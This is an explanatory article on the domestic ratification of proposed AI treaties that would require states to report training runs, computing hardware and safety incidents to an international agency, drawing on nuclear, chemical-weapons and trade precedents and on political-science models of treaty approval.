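# Ratifying an AI treaty that requires states to give information to an international agency

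## What an information duty is and who has to approve it

An information duty is a treaty obligation to supply information to an international body. States already have such duties for nuclear material, toxic chemicals, disease outbreaks and greenhouse gases. Several proposed agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would add new ones, requiring governments to tell an international agency about large training runs (the computations that produce a new model), stocks of specialised computing hardware, or serious safety incidents. Private companies hold most of this information, especially the few that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

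A government can usually sign such a treaty without anyone else's approval, but in most countries a legislature has to approve the treaty, pass laws to carry it out, or do both before it becomes binding. Legislatures have accepted some information duties with little debate and left others pending for decades. The outcome depends partly on what the treaty requires, and partly on which body votes, what majority it needs and how many times it has to vote.

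### Forms of information duty

The mildest information duty is the periodic report, in which a government sends the international body a summary at fixed intervals. Parties to the UN climate convention, for example, submit inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions. The body learns only what the government has compiled. An incident notification requires less material, but the government must send it while it still knows little and has good reason to keep quiet. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted within months of the Chernobyl disaster, requires a government to promptly report an accident whose radioactive release may harm another country.

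A declaration is a state's formal report of its own relevant sites, materials or activities. The Additional Protocol between the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting civil nuclear material to weapons, requires a detailed one. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), an article-by-article analysis for the Senate, the United States must declare its uranium mines, give a general description of every building on a nuclear site, and report exports and imports of listed equipment. It must also declare government-funded research on the nuclear fuel cycle, as well as approved plans for the next ten years. Much of this is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and other items are due quarterly, annually or after particular events. The agency may then ask for clarification.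 An AI treaty that called for a register of large data centres would work in much the same way.

With data access, the international body receives the underlying records, or a continuous feed, instead of a government's account of them. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, monitoring stations on members' territory send seismic and other readings to a data centre in Vienna. Inspection is the most intrusive form because the body's own staff visit the site. Under the Additional Protocol, IAEA inspectors must generally give the United States at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough at a site where they are already working, and in exceptional circumstances they may give less. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* describes similar notice periods in the model text for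 other states. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows challenge inspections, which a member can request at short notice if it suspects another member of a violation.

A treaty's place on this scale is only a rough guide to how much a state gives up. The Additional Protocol goes as far as inspection, yet the U.S. State Department could show the Senate many ways to withhold information or limit access. A national security exclusion lets the United States withhold information or access for activities of direct national security significance, and the United States alone decides when to use it. Under "managed access", hosts may cover equipment, clear papers from offices and log off computers before inspectors enter. The agency is not allowed to check the declarations systematically, and it must maintain strict confidentiality rules on who may see, keep and pass on what states submit. Few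 states get terms this generous. The United States accepted the protocol voluntarily, as a nuclear-weapon state, and the model text for states without nuclear weapons has no national security exclusion. A legislature considering an AI treaty would have as much reason to read its exclusions as its obligations.

Legislators have more experience with a similar-looking arrangement, the exchange of information between two governments. In the United States, for example, the CLOUD Act of 2018 authorises the executive branch to conclude data-sharing agreements with certain foreign nations (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). In such an exchange, each side knows its partner, usually gets similar information back, and can stop sending if the other side leaks. An international agency answers to many governments at once, and what a state gets in return is less direct: assurance about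 what other states are doing. The agency may also pass on what a state gives it. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) requires each member to protect information it receives in confidence from the organisation. Several of the best-known disputes over bank and tax data concern exchanges between governments, so they are good evidence of how legislators react when company or personal data leaves the country, but weaker evidence of whether they would trust an agency with it.

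### From signature to entry into force

Under most modern treaties, signing does not make a state a party. The state must also consent to be bound, usually by ratifying the treaty, though a treaty may also allow acceptance, approval or accession (joining without having signed). Yang and Fulton (2017) explain in *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the Basel Convention on Hazardous Wastes* that the obligations then hold under international law even if domestic law conflicts with them.

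Domestic approval comes between signature and ratification. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) describes the process in the United States. The president sends the signed text to the Senate. If the Senate agrees, it passes a resolution of advice and consent, and the president then decides whether to ratify. To ratify, the United States exchanges its instrument of ratification with the other parties or deposits it with a designated body. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. Some treaties, such as the test-ban treaty, also require ratification by particular states, so any one of those states can block the whole agreement.

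### Approval in the United States

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, so 34 can block one when all 100 are present. Many treaties stall before that vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a treaty goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which may report it to the full Senate or decline to act. If the committee does not act, the treaty stays with it, in principle for decades, because treaties, unlike bills, do not lapse at the end of a Congress.

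On the Senate floor, a simple majority can add terms to the resolution of ratification, but the resolution as a whole needs two-thirds. Fifty-one senators can therefore attach a term that loses the treaty some of the 67 votes it needs, or one that the president will not accept.

Commentators whom Mulligan cites estimate that more than 90 percent of American international agreements are executive agreements, which the president concludes without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Congress authorizes some of these, called congressional-executive agreements, through ordinary legislation, either in advance, as with the CLOUD Act, or after signature, as with the 2020 law approving the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. The threshold is lower than two-thirds, but both houses must pass the bill, and ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's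 own constitutional powers. The Obama administration argued that the president can also join an agreement when existing law already lets agencies carry it out. It used arguments of this sort for the Paris Agreement on climate change and the Minamata Convention on mercury. Critics reply that power to carry out an agreement is not the same as power to make one.

It is not settled which route an AI agreement would take. No court has decided which agreements must go to the Senate. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement asked the courts to decide, a federal appeals court held that this was a political question, not one for judges. The State Department considers eight factors when choosing a route, including past practice, Congress's preference and whether the agreement can take effect without new legislation. Arms control agreements have usually gone to the Senate. When consenting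 to several of these treaties, senators declared that they would consider agreements limiting US forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties.

A duty only to provide information limits no weapons, so this declaration would not cover it. That may not be enough to avoid a Senate vote, however. When Secretary of State Colin Powell recommended the Additional Protocol in 2002, he noted that the protocol contained no arms control undertakings, but President George W. Bush still sent it to the Senate for advice and consent. Senators would probably expect similar treatment for an AI agreement that the administration presented as security policy. If the agreement were part of a trade deal, there would be precedents for a vote in both houses.

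A president could also settle for a non-binding arrangement, which needs no vote. But it does not change domestic law, so it cannot require an unwilling company to report anything.

### Approval in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union can join treaties in its own right. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, which represents the member governments, needs the European Parliament's consent to conclude certain agreements, including those that set up a specific institutional framework and those in fields where Parliament and the Council legislate jointly. An AI treaty with its own agency would very likely qualify on both grounds, since Parliament and the Council adopted the EU's AI Act jointly. Parliament approves or rejects the agreement by a majority of the votes cast and cannot amend the text. The Council of Europe's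 AI convention falls under the same procedure. National security remains with the member states, so a treaty that covered it might also need approval from national parliaments.

The United Kingdom can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament. The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires a minister to lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, after which the government may ratify it unless either House has voted against. If only the House of Lords objects, the government can still ratify after laying a statement of its reasons, according to the UK Parliament's *Treaty*. If the House of Commons objects, the minister's statement starts a second period of 21 sitting days. The Act allows the minister to lay further statements, so the Commons can block ratification for as long as it keeps voting against it. A minister may also bypass the procedure and have a treaty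 ratified without laying it, according to the UK Parliament's *Treaties subject to the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 Clocks*. *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, an opinion article in the parliamentary magazine The House, calls the country an international outlier for giving its legislature so little say. Parliament has more control over domestic law, which a treaty cannot change without an Act of Parliament.

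In China, the decision belongs to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. Under the country's law on concluding treaties (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*, 1990), the Standing Committee must approve political treaties, treaties on borders and on judicial assistance, any treaty whose terms are inconsistent with Chinese law, and any that the parties have agreed to make subject to ratification. An AI treaty with an ordinary ratification clause would need its approval on the last ground alone. The treaty's wording can affect who decides, because the law leaves the decision to the State Council, China's cabinet, when a multilateral treaty provides for "acceptance" and China joins by that means.

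China's 2022 regulations, as summarised by its State Council, require officials to report treaties that affect vital national interests, including security, to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them. The party leadership would therefore already have been told about a sensitive AI treaty by the time it reached the Standing Committee, so open rejection at that stage would be surprising.

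### Conditions

A legislature that dislikes part of a treaty can approve it with conditions instead of rejecting it. The US Senate has attached conditions to its consent since 1795, when it accepted a commercial treaty with Britain only if one article did not apply to trade with the West Indies. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes several types of condition. A reservation changes the country's obligations under the treaty. An understanding states how the country interprets a vague term. Other conditions apply domestically, for example by requiring the president to certify something to the Senate or to consult its committees. (The Senate also uses the word "declaration" for a statement of its opinion, which is unrelated to a state's declaration of its sites.) The president must accept the conditions or leave the treaty unratified. Senators used this power extensively on the Chemical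 Weapons Convention in 1997.

Conditions are far more practical than amendments. If the Senate amends the text, the president has to reopen negotiations with every other party, which is very unlikely to succeed for a treaty with many members. A reservation takes effect without renegotiation, though other states may object to it, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out reservations that defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A treaty can also forbid reservations. If the treaty founds an international organisation, the Convention normally also requires the organisation's competent organ to accept the reservation. Negotiators of an AI treaty with a new agency would have to decide early how far to permit reservations. If they forbid them, they should write the exclusions that legislatures will demand into the text.

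### Implementing legislation as a second hurdle

Consent to a treaty does not by itself give officials the power to carry it out. American lawyers call a provision self-executing if it has the force of domestic law on ratification, and non-self-executing if Congress must legislate first. Mulligan notes that lower courts have indicated that provisions which spend money or create criminal liability are non-self-executing. Whether Congress must pass the necessary law once the treaty binds the country has been disputed since 1796. Alexander Hamilton argued then that the House of Representatives had to fund the treaty with Britain, while James Madison argued that it could deliberate and refuse. If Congress refuses after ratification, the country may breach the treaty.

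To avoid that, the State Department generally holds back ratification until the law is in place. This can delay ratification for decades, as it has with the Basel Convention, which controls trade in hazardous waste. The United States signed the convention in 1990, and the Senate approved it by unanimous consent in 1992. The administration of George H. W. Bush had found that the Environmental Protection Agency lacked some necessary powers, including the power to take back illegally exported waste. DENIX's *Elements of the Basel Convention* (2016), on a US Defense Department website, lists an administration bill of 1991–92 and another bill in 1994. Congress did not grant all the powers that the executive branch had sought. *Importing Critical Minerals for Recycling* (2025), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that 193 countries had joined the convention but the United States still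 had not.

Yang and Fulton, both former lawyers at the Environmental Protection Agency, dispute that the legislation was indispensable when they wrote. They argue that emergency economic powers could fill the gaps and that the government was holding itself to perfect compliance, which treaties do not demand. They may be right on the law, but an administration that wants to avoid any risk of breach will still wait for legislation. Their own comparison with the Minamata Convention supports this. The United States joined that treaty in 2013, without a Senate vote, because officials had concluded that existing law was sufficient.

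An AI treaty binds states, so a private company that holds the information owes the international agency nothing until domestic law requires it to report. The government therefore needs legal power to demand the data, punish refusal and admit inspectors to private premises. It also needs authority to pass on confidential business information (trade secrets and other company data whose release would help competitors), because the laws under which it collects such data often restrict disclosure.

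Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly requires every member to adopt the necessary measures, including criminal law, and to designate a national authority. The OPCW, the organisation in The Hague that oversees the convention, says national law is important because the inspection system is intrusive and covers private chemical firms as well as government facilities. In India, plants report to the state, while OPCW inspectors visit the plants themselves, according to *Information About the Convention*, published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. An Indian legal document on Indian Kanoon, an online law library, describes the work as the continuous collection of data from industrial units "scattered all over the country".

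Negotiators can reduce the need for new legislation by asking for less information. Under the Additional Protocol, the United States must provide information on fuel-cycle research that the government funds, authorises or controls, but for the corresponding private research it need only "make every reasonable effort" to do so. Even so, the administration planned separate implementing legislation for the protocol. A state can do without a new law only if existing statutes already cover both collecting and transferring the information, or if the government itself holds everything the treaty requires. A country that already required AI companies to report training runs to a national regulator would have some of the law it needs, but it would still have to check whether that regulator may send the reports abroad.

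## Theories of why legislatures accept or reject such duties

A two-thirds rule, or a second vote on implementing legislation, makes it easier for legislators to block an information duty but does not explain why they would want to. Some political scientists treat ratification as a bargain between a leader who has negotiated a treaty and legislators who know less about it. Others study the information itself and how disclosing it can harm whoever provides it. Most of this work concerns arms control and trade, so applying it to AI relies largely on inference.

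### Two-level games

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described a national leader as playing at two tables at once, one with foreign negotiators and the other with legislators, government agencies and interest groups. The leader needs a text that is acceptable at both. Putnam called all the agreements that would gain the necessary approval at home a country's "win-set", and a treaty is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap. Suppose one legislature would accept annual reports on large training runs but no inspections, while the other country would accept only a treaty that includes inspections. Their win-sets would not overlap, so negotiators could not find a text that both countries would approve.

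In this theory, "ratification" means any domestic decision that an agreement needs to take effect. Labour unions that refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme have, in this sense, rejected their government's deal with the International Monetary Fund. AI companies could reject a reporting duty in much the same way if the government had no legal power to make them report.

The win-set, the range of agreements a legislature would ratify, depends partly on the voting rule, since fewer agreements can attract two-thirds of the Senate than a bare majority. It also depends on how bad it would be to have no agreement. Legislators vote a treaty up or down, so they compare it with having no treaty, even if they would prefer a different text. Putnam expected self-sufficient countries to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains, because most of their citizens lose little when talks fail.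 The United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, may now be in that position. A serious accident or a rival's sudden advance could enlarge the win-set by making the lack of an agreement look worse.

A small win-set, meaning that the legislature would ratify only a narrow range of agreements, can help a government in bargaining. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the new treaty. But a small win-set also makes partners wary, because a government that negotiates in good faith may still fail to ratify the agreement, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. The Basel Convention is a fair example, as it stalled in the United States because Congress did not pass the legislation needed to implement it.

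Information duties are harder to get through a legislature than some other treaty terms because they usually apply to both sides. When a treaty cuts the other side's missiles, every further concession helps the negotiator at home, since few senators will complain that the cuts are too deep. If American negotiators win the right to surprise inspections of foreign data centres, senators who fear cheating will be pleased, but foreign inspectors may then visit American data centres too, and senators who worry about trade secrets will object. Weaker inspections would please the senators worried about trade secrets but lose the support of those who fear cheating.

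Putnam also notes that when an agreement's burdens or benefits are concentrated, the people most affected have special influence over ratification. The benefits of an AI reporting duty would be spread across the public, while most of the work and risk would fall on a small number of companies, which would probably lobby heavily. A leader can respond with side payments, which are concessions on other matters. The Carter White House offered public works projects and other concessions to senators wavering over the Panama Canal treaty. A 1974 trade law instead guaranteed trade agreements a vote without amendments and set up private-sector committees through which industries could follow the talks and learn what trade-offs their own demands would involve.

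An international commitment can also help one side of an argument at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices, which some of his economic officials wanted but Congress had been blocking. During the preparations, American negotiators had occasionally invited foreign governments to press the United States harder on oil imports. Officials who favour AI reporting for domestic reasons could use a treaty in the same way. Legislators who suspected this would have reason to doubt those officials' assurances that other countries would comply.

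### Informed endorsers

Most legislators cannot check such assurances for themselves. During the 1979 debate on a nuclear arms treaty, Senator Lawton Chiles told a reporter that the subject was so complicated that "you look around for somebody you can trust". An endorser is a trusted, well-informed person or institution whose support persuades less informed legislators that a treaty is safe.

Milner and Rosendorff (1996), in *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics*, built this into a formal model of trade agreements in which Congress has incomplete information and interest groups can supply some of it. In the model, cooperation is more likely when they do, especially where it would otherwise have failed, and less likely the more divided the government is. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, added elections, which affect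 both the chance of ratification and the terms of the agreement. They also found that a negotiator can use a hawkish legislature to get better terms abroad only under some conditions, which qualifies Putnam's point about small win-sets.

Legislators can learn from a biased endorser if they know which way it leans. If a trade association that normally fights disclosure rules supports a reporting treaty, a legislator sympathetic to business learns that the burden is probably tolerable. She would learn much less from the association's opposition, because she would have expected it.

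### The ratification premium

The saying "only Nixon could go to China" means that voters and legislators trust a hawk who makes peace with an adversary but suspect a dove who does the same. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue that a dove can also make peace, but has to make more concessions than a hawk to get an agreement ratified. They call these extra concessions the "ratification premium".

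Their model begins with how politicians value military spending. Each politician's satisfaction is

U = (1 − m) + γ × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of national resources that the country spends on its military, f is the adversary's share, and γ measures how hawkish the politician is. The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's portion of whatever the two states are disputing, which grows with its relative military effort. The politician's preferred level of spending works out at √(γf) − f. To take invented figures, if the adversary spends 10 percent, a politician with a γ of 0.9 prefers to spend 20 percent and one with a γ of 1.6 prefers 30 percent. If the country already spends 30 percent, the first politician would like to cut whether or not the adversary does. Doves in the model are presidents with strong preferences of this kind.

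In the game, chance first determines whether the adversary will honour a treaty or cheat. The president and the endorser, a legislator who specialises in defence, learn which it is. The pivotal legislator, whose vote decides whether the treaty passes, has only an estimate of the probability. The president then proposes a treaty with a certain depth of cuts, and the adversary accepts it if the cuts are deep enough. The endorser decides whether to support the treaty, and then the pivotal legislator votes.

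If the president is fairly hawkish, the pivotal legislator can infer from the signature alone that the treaty is safe, because such a president would never make these cuts if the adversary was going to cheat. A dovish president might want the cuts even then, so the legislator looks to the endorser, who is assumed to oppose cuts that the adversary was not going to match.

Relying on an endorsement works smoothly if the endorser is no more hawkish than the pivotal legislator. But defence specialists in Congress tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, and may refuse to endorse a sound treaty because its cuts are too deep for them. The president can then propose shallower cuts that the specialist will support, or propose deeper ones without an endorsement and risk rejection. The pivotal legislator has to reject unendorsed treaties some of the time, even though they may be sound, because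 if she always accepted them, dovish presidents would send her unsound ones as well.

Kreps and colleagues show that an endorsement can still inform other legislators when the president wins it with a side payment. The endorser's price has to cover what she loses by accepting the treaty, plus any partisan satisfaction she gives up by letting the president succeed. She loses more if the adversary is going to cheat, so her price is higher. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a senator would want $10 billion in new defence programmes to support a treaty that the adversary will honour, and $40 billion to support one that it will break. Her colleagues can conclude that the treaty is safe if she settles for $10 billion, even though everyone knows that the president bought her support, but they should vote no if she holds out for $40 billion and gets it.

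Paying the endorser is also cheaper than paying the pivotal legislator directly. The pivotal legislator does not know whether the treaty is sound, so the president would have to offer her more than any president with an unsound treaty would be willing to pay. The payment to the endorser will usually be extra military spending in areas that the treaty does not cover. A road or a dam would look unseemly and weaken the endorser's claim to have judged the treaty on security grounds.

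Inferring from the price of an endorsement whether the adversary will cheat would be harder in practice than in the model. The pivotal legislator would have to see the whole payment and know roughly what the endorser would demand in each case. Partisanship has the same effect in the model as extra hawkishness, and Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that observers can hardly tell the two apart. A high price might therefore mean that the adversary will cheat, or only that the endorser dislikes the president. Polarisation makes the price harder to interpret and also raises the premium, which gives dovish presidents a reason to prefer executive agreements.

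### Four arms control treaties

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of agreements with Moscow, each pairing a Republican president with a Democrat. Richard Nixon's 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) had two parts. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Nixon submitted the other part, a five-year limit on new missile launchers, to both houses as an executive agreement, and it passed the Senate 88–2 and the House 329–7. Nixon gave up little in return for this support. To keep the Joint Chiefs of Staff on board, the administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, steps that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later said they were "determined to do anyway". Nixon also backed an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, calling for equal limits in the next agreement.

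Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. He had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and he had cancelled the B-1, so hawks in both parties distrusted him. The Joint Chiefs eventually supported the treaty, but he still needed a senator's endorsement. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, also opposed it. That left Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom colleagues respected on military matters. Nunn and two other senators asked for real increases in the defence budget of at least 4 to 5 percent a year, while Carter had requested 3 percent. Carter resisted for months, then announced an increase of about 4 percent on December 12. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty. Dan Caldwell, whose history of the debate Kreps and colleagues cite, believed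 that the Senate would have approved the treaty if the vote had been held in mid to late August.

The second pair came after the Cold War. George W. Bush's Moscow treaty of 2002 committed each side to reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within a decade. It had no inspection system of its own and relied on the one in the 1991 START I treaty. Senator John Kerry called it flimsy and tried to strengthen its verification, but the Senate rejected his proposal 50–45 and then approved the treaty 95–0 in March 2003. Bush answered the critics with arguments and made essentially no concessions.

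Barack Obama's New START treaty of 2010, which set a limit of 1,550 warheads, was harder to pass than he expected. When he submitted it to the Senate, he offered $80 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal, and he later raised the total to about $85 billion. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defence. Much of this was aimed at Jon Kyl, the Republican whip, who withdrew his support in November anyway. Obama kept the offer in place and gained the support of Bob Corker, a Republican from Tennessee, instead. Several former Republican secretaries of state also supported the treaty. The Senate approved it by 71–26, and about a third of the Republicans who voted were in favour.

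The pattern fits the theory, but four cases are too few to confirm it. Nunn was slightly less conservative than the pivotal senator on the ideology scores Kreps and colleagues use, so he is an imperfect example of their hawkish endorser. Relations with Moscow were also worse when the Democrats sought ratification. New START needed a newly negotiated inspection system because START I had expired in December 2009, and Kreps and colleagues accept that this invited more scrutiny. This difference is the most relevant to information duties, since Obama may have made some of his concessions because of the inspections rather than his reputation as a dove.

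In a debate over AI, the dove would be a president who wanted to make AI companies report their training runs whatever other countries did. Such a president would struggle to convince sceptical legislators that foreign governments would report honestly too. A member of the armed services or intelligence committees might reassure those legislators in return for, say, more money for military AI or for protecting companies from espionage.

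Bargaining over an AI treaty would probably involve more interest groups than bargaining over missile treaties did. Kreps and colleagues point out that few interest groups engage directly with arms control, whereas trade agreements mobilise many. Wider mobilisation means that more groups want something in return for their support, and it reduces the president's advantage in information. AI looks more like trade in this respect, since the companies that would have to report know more about their systems than the government does.

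### The disclosure dilemma

In the ratification premium model, the downside of a treaty is the military effort that a country gives up. Under a pure information duty, a country gives up no weapons, and the main downside is what happens after it hands over the information. Carnegie and Carson give a general account of that downside in *Secrets in Global Governance*.

Carnegie and Carson consider a government or company that knows something relevant to whether a state is obeying international rules. Revealing it may bring what they call an incrimination benefit, such as exposing a rival's violation, but it may also bring an adaptation cost if others respond in ways that harm whoever disclosed it. A disclosure dilemma exists when both are substantial. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders were able to return to the sites and destroy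 the evidence. Disclosing commercial data can have similar effects. If a regulator published the details of a bank's loans to show that a country's financial system was sound, it might start a run on the bank. Removing the sensitive parts does not always help, because what remains may be too vague to convince anyone.

Carnegie and Carson propose a confidentiality system, in which an international organisation receives the sensitive material, checks it in private and publishes only its conclusions. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal adopted procedures to protect confidential information, and the United States then gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders. Carnegie and Carson estimate that almost half of international organisations have some process of this kind. They also test their argument statistically. An organisation has to earn a reputation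 for security over time, they add, and they caution that confidentiality makes it less open and lets powerful states influence which cases get attention by choosing what to share.

Carnegie and Carson's theory applies only partly to treaty reporting. It mainly explains why states and companies volunteer information, often intelligence about somebody else's conduct. A state that volunteers information chooses what to disclose and when, and hopes to gain from the result. An information duty requires a state to report on itself, on a schedule, even when the facts are embarrassing. A state that declares its own data centres gets no benefit from incriminating another state, only whatever assurance other states' declarations provide. The adaptation costs still apply, because an AI company whose training plans leaked would lose ground to competitors whether it had volunteered them or reported them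 under a treaty. Good confidentiality rules should therefore reduce resistance to an information duty, but they do not by themselves give a legislature a reason to want one.

### Transparency and security

Even an agency that never leaked to the public might reveal too much to an adversary. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must show enough to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so much that the monitoring side could exploit what it learns in a war or an arms race. For example, to prove that a weapon is absent from its military bases, a state has to disclose where the bases are, which makes them easier to attack (*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, 2021).

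Coe and Vaynman formalise this with one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. They show separately that similar results hold when both can arm. In simplified notation, the first state has no reason to cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where τ is the probability that monitoring catches a secret programme before it succeeds, λ is the programme's chance of success in each period, and k is what it costs. G is the gain from success compared with being punished, S is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, and δ discounts the future. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward that the state expects to lose, either because monitoring catches it or because its new weapons become known. The faster or more valuable the secret programme, the higher τ has to be.

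If spying and satellites already reveal enough, states can agree without inspections. The naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and no agreement followed.

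When states need inspections, the same openness that raises τ may also help the monitoring side in a conflict. Iraq after 1991 is the clearest case. The office that concealed its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the concealment would also learn about his security. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections to protect the regime, although it no longer had the weapons.

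If monitoring had no side effects of this kind, their model implies that a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because inspectors could watch everything. Negotiators therefore need monitoring that shows whether a state is complying and reveals little else. In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections instead. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

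Whether AI would be an easy or a hard case depends on what the treaty requires. Large data centres are difficult to hide, and private companies own most of them, which in Coe and Vaynman's account lowers the security risk of an inspection. But the same chips can serve permitted and restricted purposes, so an inspector who only counted data centres would learn little about what runs in them. A closer inspection might expose the models themselves or military work. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies this trade-off to AI and warns that, while some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity, states that hope to win a lasting monopoly in AI may have no comparable reason for restraint.

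An international agency might ease the problem if it reported only whether each state was complying. Both sides would have to trust the agency to expose violations and keep out spies. The CIA's infiltration of the inspectors in Iraq shows why that trust is hard to win. Carnegie and Carson's confidentiality system is therefore needed for security as well as commerce.

Coe and Vaynman explain why governments fail to reach agreements, which is a step before ratification. But they also claim that domestic quarrels over arms control arise only because the trade-off is usually so severe that each side refuses the monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. Milner's *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (1997) takes nearly the opposite view, that the domestic contest shapes cooperation and the likelihood of cheating does not. Neither claim seems right in its strong form. The trade-off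 alone does not easily explain why the Moscow treaty and New START, which imposed similar limits on weapons, met very different receptions. Against Milner's claim, Carter lost his chance of ratifying SALT II when events abroad changed what senators believed about Soviet intentions.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose that a legislator approves an information duty if

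qB − (1 − q)L − D > 0

where q is the probability that the other side will comply, B is the benefit if it does, L is the loss if it cheats, and D is the cost of disclosure, which her own country bears in either case. All the figures here are invented. With B = 3, L = 2 and D = 0.5, she approves only if q is above 0.5. If better confidentiality rules halve D to 0.25, she approves at anything above 0.45.

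Suppose that D is 0.5 and she puts q at 0.4, so she intends to vote no. A senator on the intelligence committee then endorses the treaty. She believes this senator would endorse 80 percent of treaties that the other side will honour and 20 percent of those it will break. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate is (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.73, so she votes yes. If the endorsement came instead from a party loyalist who would support 90 percent of treaties that the other side will honour and 80 percent of those it will break, q would rise only to about 0.43 and she would still vote no. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, an endorsement from the right person, obtained at the right price, removes all doubt and raises q to 1.

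An endorsement of this kind gives the legislator no information about D, her country's loss from disclosure. If she thought D was 3 or more, she would vote no even if she were certain that the other side would comply. She would need reassurance from someone who understood that loss, perhaps the companies.

The calculation also treats q and D as separate, whereas Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that they tend to rise together. More intrusive monitoring makes cheating riskier, and it also reveals more. With B and L unchanged, three versions of the same treaty might look like this:

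| Version of the duty | Chance of compliance (q) | Cost of disclosure (D) | Lowest acceptable q | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short annual report | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| Report with limited inspections | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Unrestricted inspections | 0.65 | 1.50 | 0.70 | −0.25 |

The legislator rejects the mildest version of the treaty because it does too little to deter cheating, and the most intrusive version because it reveals too much. If negotiators responded to her rejection of the mildest version by weakening the treaty, they would move it further from what she would accept.

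## Statistical studies of ratification and surveys of the public

Researchers can check parts of these theories against the record of hundreds of treaties. Legislatures more often leave a treaty pending than vote it down, so most of this research measures delay. The usual method is survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after treatment. For treaties, it estimates how much a factor such as a voting rule lengthens or shortens the time to ratification, and it can take account of treaties that have not yet been ratified.

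### Competition for the Senate's time

Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015), collected data on 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that needed the Senate's consent. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years, and the Senate took about two more years on average to consent. Roughly a quarter of the 352 never completed the process. Presidents held back only 32, so most of these failures came after the treaty reached the Senate.

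Kelley and Pevehouse argue that some of these treaties had enough support but were set aside for other business. The Law of the Sea convention has been before the Senate since 1994, at times with more than two-thirds of senators in favour. Barack Obama, as a senator, joined a letter urging President George W. Bush to submit the tobacco control convention, but six years into his own presidency he had not submitted it. Opponents who are too few to defeat a treaty can still use up days of debate, and Senate leaders would rather spend those days on domestic bills. Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who supported many treaties, complained in 2009 that this made the leaders of both parties reluctant to force votes.

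If time is the constraint, treaties should move faster when the Senate has less other work. The Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, when domestic legislation slows down, and 4.2 in years with no federal election. The theory also predicts that a president with more allies in Congress will submit treaties more slowly, because he can use the time to pass domestic laws. Kelley and Pevehouse also found that when the share of seats held by the president's party rose from 35 to 50 percent, the predicted median time before submission grew by nearly three years.

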